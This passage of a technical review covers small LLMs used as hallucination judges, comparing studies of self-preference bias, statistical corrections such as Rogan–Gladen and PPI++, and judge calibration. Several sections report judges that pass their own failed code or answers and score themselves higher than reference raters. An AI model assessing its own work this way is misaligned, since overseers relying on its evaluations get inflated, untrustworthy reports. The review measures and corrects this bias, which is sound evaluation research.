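| Judge | Picked the right answer | Was right when it picked its own | Picked its own wrong answer over a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.2% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3% | 41.2% | 53.7% |
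| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.2% | 67.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.4% | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.1% | 84.1% | 73.5% |

The last column seems to leave out ties. Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's on only 28 of 1,000 questions, which can't amount to the reported 58.7% unless most of the pairs were ties and weren't counted. With ties excluded, a judge choosing at random would score about 50% in both the first and last columns. Several small judges score close to that, so their results are evidence that they didn't know the facts, but only weak evidence that they favoured their own answers.

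How often a judge picked its own wrong answer depended heavily on which model wrote the right one. When Qwen2.5-7B was wrong, it picked its own answer 98.3% of the time if the right answer came from Llama-3.2-1B, but only 13.5% of the time if it came from GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o explained its answers more convincingly. The study doesn't report how often each judge picked a third model's wrong answer. That figure would help to separate self-preference from a general failure to recognise the right answer.

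The judges made fewer harmful choices on factual questions when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The rate fell from 63.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 48.1% to 41.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.4% to 63.3% for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Judging one text against one criterion

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges one text and one yes-or-no criterion at a time. This is closer to hallucination judging than comparing two answers is. The criteria came from instructions such as "no commas", from tests that code had to pass, and from HealthBench's medical conversations. A program determined the correct verdicts for the instructions and the code, and a vote of five large models determined them for HealthBench.

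Their measure compares the judge's errors on its own text with its errors on other models' text:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Dividing by the second share corrects for the general leniency of small judges described earlier. The table shows both shares for the three small judges and for GPT-5, a much stronger hosted model.

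| Judge | Instructions: own / others | Code: own / others | Medical: own / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% / 95.8% | 13.9% / 9.0% | 56.1% / 48.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.1% / 85.5% | 59.7% / 61.5% | 39.8% / 38.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.9% / 69.7% | 28.8% / 13.0% | 42.4% / 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% / 14.9% | 38.0% / 1.9% | 8.3% / 5.4% |

Qwen3 4B passed its own failed code 2.2 times as often as other models' failed code, but it was slightly stricter with its own medical answers. Gemma 3 12B treated its own text much like other models' text on all three tests. On the instruction test, Gemma 3 4B passed its own failed responses only 1.03 times as often as other models'. Self-preference is a minor problem for a judge like this, because it missed nearly every failure regardless of which model wrote the text.

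GPT-5's ratio on code was 20, the highest of the 12 judges. This could be partly because a strong model's mistakes are subtle and hard for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping texts by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups but stayed well above 1, and Qwen3 4B's stayed between 1.4 and 2.3 in every group.

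Even a modest ratio can change a ranking. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher than the reference did on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for its average leniency towards all models. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher.

Judges were no less likely to favour their own text on criteria about accuracy than on criteria about completeness or communication quality. Criteria that describe a fault, such as "contains inaccurate information", raised the odds of self-preference by about 8% compared with criteria that describe a merit. A prompt to check whether a summary "contains an unsupported statement" also describes a fault.

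### Judges that mark themselves down

Self-preference can also run the other way. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. To allow for a judge's general taste in writing, the measure subtracts a baseline:

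self-preference = share of equal pairs where the judge picks its own answer twice − share of equal pairs by other models where it picks a given answer twice

Eight models favoured their own text, nine favoured text by others and three had scores near zero. Scores ranged from −22.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +30.7 for the 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash-Chat. The table shows the scores of the four small judges and how often each recognised the better answer when the answers differed in quality by at least 2.5 points out of 10.

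| Judge | Own answer | Baseline | Self-preference, in points | Correct on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.8% | 41.8% | +18.1 | 78% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 3.0% | 8.2% | −5.2 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |

Llama-3.2-3B must have chosen almost entirely by position, because it picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, while a judge choosing at random would do so in 25%. Its near-zero score is therefore not evidence that it is fair. On easy pairs, it did no better than chance.

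Position bias also limits what the scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo can show. Llama-3.1-8B had a baseline of 8.0%, so its score could not have gone below −8.0 points, and its actual score of −6.0 is close to that minimum. At that score, the judge consistently picked its own answer only a quarter as often as other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the same model slightly favoured itself, but they averaged its probabilities over both orders and so counted every pair. Yang and colleagues counted only the minority of pairs on which this judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

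Gemma-3-12B strongly preferred its own answers here but showed almost no such preference in the tests by Pombal and colleagues. The difference may be due to the format, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a criterion.

In one medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), every judge favoured its own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the average rank from the other seven judges (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

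The gap of 1.22 positions slightly overstates each judge's bias. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes others down, so the ranks each answer gets from the seven other judges are a little too low. If every judge raises its own answer by x positions, the other seven answers fall by x/7 on average, and the measured gap is x + x/7. A gap of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a bias of about 1.07 positions.

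None of the eight judges was small. The smallest with a published size was Qwen3.8-27B, and the others included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The results do show that self-preference persists in recent, capable models.

### Familiar text, recognised text or repeated mistakes

One explanation is that judges prefer text that is familiar to them, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity shows how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next,

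perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p )

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model chose tokens it gave a high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour their own text, using pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Four of six open models, including Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, favoured low-perplexity answers (those more predictable to the judge) more strongly than people did. When the perplexity gap was the same, these four judges picked their own text about as often as other models' text. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the judges preferred familiar text, and that their own text was usually the most familiar. The six judges date from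 2023, but later Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also followed perplexity more than people did.

Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. They sorted the texts each judge saw into four equal groups by perplexity and compared the judge's own texts with others in the same group. In the most familiar group, which contained most of the judges' own texts, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical criteria and 0.94 for instructions. Judges therefore still favoured their own texts on two of the three tests, though only barely on medical criteria. These figures are pooled across nine open-weight judges, six of which have more than 14 billion parameters. Each group is also broad enough that a judge's own texts could still be the most familiar ones in it.

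The two studies may be measuring different things. Familiar style could easily sway a judge choosing between two chatbot answers, but it should matter less when the judge is deciding whether code passes a test. Chen, Wang and colleagues found some evidence that style matters. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's self-preference score fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points. Most of the preference remained, so the content of the answers probably mattered too.

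Another explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine judges whether they had written each text. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own texts that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. On instructions, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to show a clear difference. The link on code doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a judge might be more likely to claim a text if it rates the text highly. Ansari and colleagues also found that telling judges who wrote each answer slightly weakened their self-preference, by 0.094 positions, which would be surprising if judges favoured answers for carrying their own name.

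The explanation most relevant to hallucinations is that a judge repeats its own mistakes. If a model has wrongly learned that a bridge opened in 1934, it will write that date and later accept it as correct. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise its own writing or prefer its style. The explanation would fit the results on factual questions, and it could also explain why Qwen3 4B passed so much of its own failed code. The grouping by difficulty doesn't rule it out, because a model can still miss its own mistake when most other judges spot it easily.

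Different models can also make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at code tests that every model's program had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". Five large judges from five companies agreed with one another more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.154), which means they tended to wrongly pass the same code.

### When the judge has the source document

None of these six studies had judges check summaries for hallucinations against a source. A source should reduce the bias, since the judge can look up a fact instead of relying on the memory that produced the error. But it won't help if the model misreads the source the same way when judging as it did when writing. For example, a model that writes "because" in its summary of the Mill Lane article has taken the repair costs as the reason for the closure, and it may well do so again as a judge.

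The closest evidence comes from translation, where Chen, Wang and colleagues gave judges the German original and two English versions. A version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training had a self-preference score of 2.5 points against Qwen2.5-7B on this task, compared with 21.6 points against Llama-3.1-70B on open-ended questions. The lower translation score is consistent with the source text reducing self-preference, but the opponents differed and the judges were assessing overall translation quality rather than factuality alone.

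The instruction tests also resemble faithfulness checks in that the judge can see everything it needs. On these tests the three small judges had ratios of 1.03 to 1.06, compared with up to 2.2 on code, where a judge has to work out what the program does. Self-preference in faithfulness checks may therefore be slight for a wrong name or date and larger for claims that require inference.

A modest difference in miss rates would distort a comparison between two summarisers. Suppose both hallucinate in 20% of summaries, and one of them is also the judge and raises no false alarms. If it misses 28.8% of the hallucinations in its own summaries and 13.0% of those in the other model's, as Qwen3 4B did with code failures, the measured rates will be 14.2% and 17.4%. The judge's own summaries will look about 3 points better, even though both models hallucinate equally often.

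A developer can test whether a judge favours its own text by collecting summaries that people have labelled as hallucinated, some written by the judge's own model and some by other models, and comparing the judge's miss rates on the two groups. The groups need to be fairly large. With 100 summaries in each, a difference between miss rates of 30% and 20% could be due to chance, while with 300 in each it probably would not be.

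### Does a judge from another family help?

Using a different model from the same family as the judge may not remove the bias. On code, Qwen3 4B passed failing answers from other Qwen models 1.41 times as often as failing answers from unrelated models, and Gemma 3 4B's ratio for other Gemma models was 1.27. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B overrated the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points. Leniency towards weak models doesn't fully explain this, because Gemma 3 4B overrated Llama 4 Maverick by only 0.5 points, even though Maverick had a lower reference score than any of the Gemma models.

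Not all judges favour models from their own family. Gemma 3 12B's family ratios were between 0.94 and 1.04, and two large Llama judges were stricter with Llama models than with others on HealthBench. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is biased because it shares a family with the model it grades, but choosing a judge from another family removes one source of doubt.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five large judges from different families. On code, it clearly reduced self-preference for four of the five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On instructions, none of the reductions was clear. They credit the improvement mainly to accurate judges and partly to mixing families, but their analysis used the average self-preference of the individual judges,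 not the self-preference of the panel's vote, so it doesn't show why the panels reduced self-preference.

The company name is also only a rough guide to how closely two models are related. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judges can favour models trained on data those judges generated. HalluGuard is a version of Qwen3-4B trained on Qwen3-32B's replies, so it is not an outside judge of Qwen summaries. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. The resulting models had self-preference scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the companies' own chat versions. Shared training data seems to make two models' answers and judgments more alike, even when the models come from different families.

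A judge's accuracy still matters more than whether it belongs to the same model family as the writer. Gemma 3 4B would be an outside judge for code written by Qwen models, but it gave the right verdict on only 46% of the code tests, compared with 67% for Qwen3 4B.

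## How should a hallucination rate from a small judge be read and corrected?

The share of texts that a judge flags can differ from the true hallucination rate by tens of percentage points, even if the judge has good balanced accuracy. People can correct this figure by labelling a random sample of the texts. With a typical small judge, the corrected rate gets most of its precision from the human labels and only a little from the judge.

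### Equal accuracy, very different rates

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had six models check 2,675 RAGTruth responses against their sources. Two had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%, but made different kinds of errors. The 27-billion-parameter Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, whose size is undisclosed, missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Neither is a small judge, but the arithmetic for correcting a hallucination rate is the same for judges of any size.

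The table shows what these error rates would produce on 10,000 texts, 1,000 of which contain hallucinations.

| | Perplexity Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated texts flagged | 685 | 941 |
| Sound texts flagged | 288 | 2,592 |
| Measured hallucination rate | 9.7% | 35.3% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 27% |

Perplexity Decider's estimate of 9.7% is close to the true 10% only because its 315 missed hallucinations and 288 false alarms nearly cancel out. On the RAGTruth responses themselves, 35% of which contained hallucinations, the same error rates give estimates of 26% for Perplexity Decider and 52% for GPT-6 Sol. A judge's estimate is correct only when the true rate equals its false alarm rate divided by the sum of its false alarm and miss rates. This value is 9% for Perplexity Decider and 83% for GPT-6 Sol. Each judge overestimates true rates below its value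 and underestimates those above it.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar mismatch on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had similar balanced accuracy (73.3% and 73.8%), but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1%.

### Working back to the true rate

Let h be the true hallucination rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The judge flags the hallucinated texts that it doesn't miss, plus some of the sound ones, so the measured rate r is

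r = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f = f + h(1 − m − f)

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the two judges in the table, this gives

- Perplexity Decider: (9.73% − 3.2%) / (1 − 0.315 − 0.032) = 6.53% / 0.653 = 10%
- GPT-6 Sol: (35.33% − 28.8%) / (1 − 0.059 − 0.288) = 6.53% / 0.653 = 10%

The formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

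The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is the same for both judges. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies errors. At a balanced accuracy of 75%, the denominator is 0.5, and a 2-point error in the false alarm rate shifts the corrected rate by up to 4 points. At 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and the same error can shift the corrected rate by 10 points. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the judge flags sound and hallucinated texts equally often. A corrected rate below zero means either the sample was too small or the error rates don't fit the texts.

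### How many human labels does it take?

The miss and false alarm rates have to come from texts that people have labelled. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 summaries, and people label another 400 chosen at random from the same source. If the true hallucination rate is 10%, only about 40 of the 400 contain hallucinations, and only those 40 can be used to estimate the miss rate. For a judge that misses 31.5% of hallucinations, the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. Mistakes in the human labels also distort the result.

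The correction uses the human labels inefficiently because it takes only the judge's error rates from them. The share of hallucinated texts in the labeled sample is already an estimate of the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the corrected rate with this simpler estimate, assuming the same number of labels and unlimited texts for the judge. Its formula implies that when half the texts contain hallucinations, which is the best case, a judge with equal miss and false alarm rates needs a balanced accuracy of about 85% before the correction is more precise than the human labels alone. If only 10% of the texts contain hallucinations, the judge needs about 93%. The best small models on LLM-AggreFact score about 78%.

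### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It doesn't estimate the two error rates at all. Instead, it measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on the labelled sample and subtracts that gap:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled texts − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

If the judge flags 35% of the unlabelled texts and 36% of the sample, and people find hallucinations in 11% of the sample, the corrected rate is 35% − (36% − 11%) = 10%. The method also works for averages of scores from 1 to 5, where miss and false alarm rates aren't defined.

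A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled texts − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels. In the example of 400 labels, it would be about 0.64 for a judge like Perplexity Decider and 0.25 for one like GPT-6 Sol.

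*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for large samples. The table uses the paper's formulas to give 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the same example with a true rate of 10%. The third judge is the one from the worked example in the opening section.

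| Method | Like Perplexity Decider | Like GPT-6 Sol | Catches 6 of 10, wrongly flags 9 of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.5 | ±6.7 | ±6.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 | ±4.5 | ±3.6 |
| PPI++ | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | ±2.7 |

Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone for all three judges. With the third judge, 400 labels give an estimate about as precise as 480 labels would without a judge, a saving of about 80 labels. The saving rises to about 290 with a judge like Perplexity Decider, mainly because it raises few false alarms when most texts are sound.

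Prediction-powered inference requires labels for a random sample of the texts being evaluated. If a developer reuses labels from an older set with a different share of hallucinations, the result can be biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias, provided that the judge's miss and false alarm rates stay the same. Those rates often change when the texts come from a different model.

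### Comparing two systems

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, used LLM-AggreFact to test whether five automatic evaluators could estimate the error rates of the systems that wrote the texts. The evaluators were three MiniCheck models, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and two hosted GPT models. On summaries of media interviews, all five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, yet GPT-4 Turbo understated every system's error rate and the two smaller MiniCheck models overstated it. GPT-4 Turbo's largest error was 12.9 points for single claims and rose to 29.8 points for whole summaries, because mistakes on individual claims accumulate.

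The size of the error also varied between systems. On recent news, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged the room for improvement by 7.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter systems and by 0.8 points for the large ones. Across the datasets with enough systems to compare, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20% of the pairs of systems, either reporting a significant difference that the human labels didn't show or missing one that they did.

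Godbole and Jia then tried to correct Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates on RAGTruth, using labels from one system to correct the rates of the other five. The table shows the average size of the remaining error, in percentage points.

| Texts | No correction | Rogan–Gladen | Cut-off chosen to match the human rate | Cut-off chosen for best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
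| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Prose written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four sets of texts. It did worst when the labelled texts came from GPT-3.5, which hallucinated least and so provided few hallucinations for estimating how many the checker catches. In that case, the corrected rates for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were off by 65.6 points on average. Choosing a cut-off so that the checker flagged as many texts as people did was much safer. The cut-off with the best balanced accuracy gave worse rates than no adjustment at all, so the right cut-off depends on what the developer will use it for.

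#### Does newer work confirm this?

Newer studies support these findings, and one found a more serious failure in small prompted judges. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer the same 300 questions. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual errors. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). The judges compared each answer with a short reference answer. The table shows the share of answers flagged as hallucinated when the prompt told the judges to look for contradictions and false claims.

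| Labels from | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0% | 29.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0% | 32.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

By the human labels, Mistral-7B hallucinated most, but all three judges flagged its answers less often than Llama-3-8B's. Llama-3-8B, as a judge, completely reversed the human ranking and rated Mistral-7B best. In Godbole and Jia's tests, no evaluator reversed a significant difference between two systems. Mistral-7B's answers were longer, which may have given the judges more details to check from memory.

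Correcting one system's hallucination rate with the judge's error rates on another system can give a badly wrong estimate. Llama-3-8B missed 51% of the hallucinations in Gemma's answers and 76% of those in Mistral's. Applying the error rates from Gemma's answers to Mistral raises Mistral's estimated rate only from 12.7% to 15.6%, while the rate based on human judgments is 51.0%. Applying the error rates from Mistral's answers to Gemma raises Gemma's estimated rate from 22.3% to 95%, while the rate based on human judgments is 38.0%.

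The wording of the criterion also changed the rates. A second prompt defined a hallucination as anything the reference answer didn't support. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 66% to 73% of each model's answers, compared with 33% to 47% in the table. Many of the extra flags were on true details that the short reference answers didn't mention.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with larger judges. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of Mistral Large, one of the two judges, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at judging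 Gemma's answers, which no correction formula can fully fix.

Liu, Xue and colleagues' results suggest one reason a judge's error rates differ between the systems it evaluates. Perplexity Decider caught 96% of the RAGTruth responses that had three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. A stronger model tends to make isolated mistakes, so a judge like this would miss a larger share of its hallucinations and exaggerate its advantage over weaker models. Perplexity Decider's balanced accuracy was 85% on responses from Llama 2 and Mistral-7B and only 54% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

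### Is the judge right as often as it is confident?

A judge that reports a probability with each verdict offers two further possibilities. A developer can send the uncertain texts to a better judge, and can also estimate the hallucination rate by averaging the probabilities. Both depend on calibration. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the verdicts to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

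calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If half of a judge's verdicts have 90% confidence and 75% of those are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 55% of those are right, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful for finding doubtful cases. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts.

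#### Five models that return only a label and a probability

Perplexity Decider is one of five decision models that Liu, Xue and colleagues compared with GPT-6 Sol. The full test had 9,852 items from six datasets and covered five types of hallucination. Only the source test included a document to check against. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Model | False facts | Invented facts | Unsupported by the source | Self-contradiction | Broken instructions |
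|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75.0% | 80.7% | 82.5% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| d1 | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.8% | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Clef | 72.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% | 61.3% | 64.5% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78.9% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.8% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.6% | 82.0% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| Best three decision models in sequence | 81.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 71.4% |

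Clef and Perplexity Decider have 27 billion parameters each, and the sizes of the other three are undisclosed, so none of the five is known to be a small judge.

All five decision models were overconfident on average. For four of them, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 points. The gap was 18 points for GPT-6 Luna and 16 for GPT-6 Sol, though GPT-6 Sol's figure isn't strictly comparable because it wrote out its own confidence estimate. GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its errors. For the five decision models, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one in 67% to 73% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

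The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%. A calibration test on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of calibration on another, so a developer who averages a judge's probabilities to get a hallucination rate would need labels from the same kind of text to know whether the average is right.

The last row of the table shows the effect of passing uncertain items from one model to another. For each type, the most accurate decision model judged every item first and passed the items it was least confident about to the second most accurate, which could pass some to the third. Liu, Xue and colleagues used four fifths of the data to choose what share of items to pass on, and tested those choices on the rest. On the first three types, the sequence beat its best model alone by 1.6 to 2.8 points and roughly matched GPT-6 Sol at 1% to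 3% of the cost. It gained almost nothing on self-contradictions and broken instructions. A majority vote of the same three models did worse than the best one alone on three of the five types.

Do Rosario and Atef found less benefit from using confidence to choose which claims to send to a second model. Sending Jev's uncertain claims to GPT-6 Astra gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at about a third of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra for every claim, but sending the same share of claims at random did as well. The combined system also accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

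A second judge can't fix the first judge's high-confidence errors because it never sees those items, and it might miss the errors even if it did. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports that on rubric tasks other judges repeated Jev's most confident errors in 96% of their verdicts.

#### Are small open judges calibrated?

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in two judges with 8 billion parameters, a prompted Llama model and J1, a version trained to judge. The judges chose the better of two answers, so this is only indirect evidence about hallucination detection. The study compared three sources of confidence: the confidence the judge states, the share of ten runs that gave the same verdict, and a probe, which is a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the verdict is right.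 The table shows the calibration error.

| Test | Llama 8B: stated | Llama 8B: ten runs | Llama 8B: probe | J1 8B: stated | J1 8B: ten runs | J1 8B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.075 | 0.213 | 0.261 | 0.069 |
| JudgeBench | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| RewardBench | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |

On the two harder tests, the judges' stated confidence was off by 17 to 26 points on average, and J1's was further off than the untrained model's. Errors were low on RewardBench, but it is an easier test, so a judge that always states high confidence can get a low error there even if its confidence is no higher when it is right. The probes needed only one run and did best on the harder tests, but they were underconfident on RewardBench.

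Small models may be better calibrated when they are given a source text. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B's calibration error on trivia questions was 0.255 from memory and 0.158 with a passage. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 0.411 and 0.244. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the result may carry over to faithfulness judges, which are also given a source.

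Two studies tested small decision models that pass uncertain items to another model. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used CLM, an open model that *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists at 8 billion parameters. It accepted CLM's verdicts only above a confidence threshold chosen to give 97% accuracy on a separate set, and sent the rest to a stronger judge. The stronger judge received 92% to 100% of the items on every benchmark, including HaluEval, so CLM saved almost no work. The results in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) were slightly better. On general decision tasks, the 9-billion-parameter Nimble was right 68.5% of the time and Qwen3-14B 68.0%. Passing 31% of the items from Nimble to Qwen raised accuracy to 70.8%. In most of the other combinations, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

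Human labels on a judge's low-confidence verdicts can correct those verdicts but can't replace a random sample. A judge makes more mistakes when its confidence is low, so the error rate on those texts would be too high for the rest. Some of the human labeling should therefore go to texts chosen at random, including those with high-confidence verdicts.

### What to state alongside a judged rate

A judged hallucination rate is much easier to interpret if it comes with the numbers behind it, as in this invented example:

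> The judge flagged 15% of 10,000 summaries. Two people labelled another 400 random summaries from the same model without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found hallucinations in 40. The judge caught 24 of those and wrongly flagged 36 of the other 360. The hallucination rate after correction with PPI++ is 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 13%.

From this, a reader can work out the miss rate (40%), the false alarm rate (10%) and how little the judge adds to the human labels. Fiedler recommends reporting all of these, along with the correction method and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers. If the judge's confidence affected any verdicts, its calibration error should also be reported. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues this for language model evaluation in general.

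The report should also state whether the rate measures faithfulness or factuality, and whether it is a percentage of claims or of whole texts. To repeat the measurement, others need the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the temperature, the cut-off and the way unreadable replies were handled.

Comparing two systems requires human labels for each, and the judge's miss and false alarm rates on each. If those error rates clearly differ between the systems, one set of labels can't correct both hallucination rates. Both systems should process the same source documents, and the interval should cover the difference between their hallucination rates. When the judge is weak or treats the systems differently, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the formula that gives the most favourable result.
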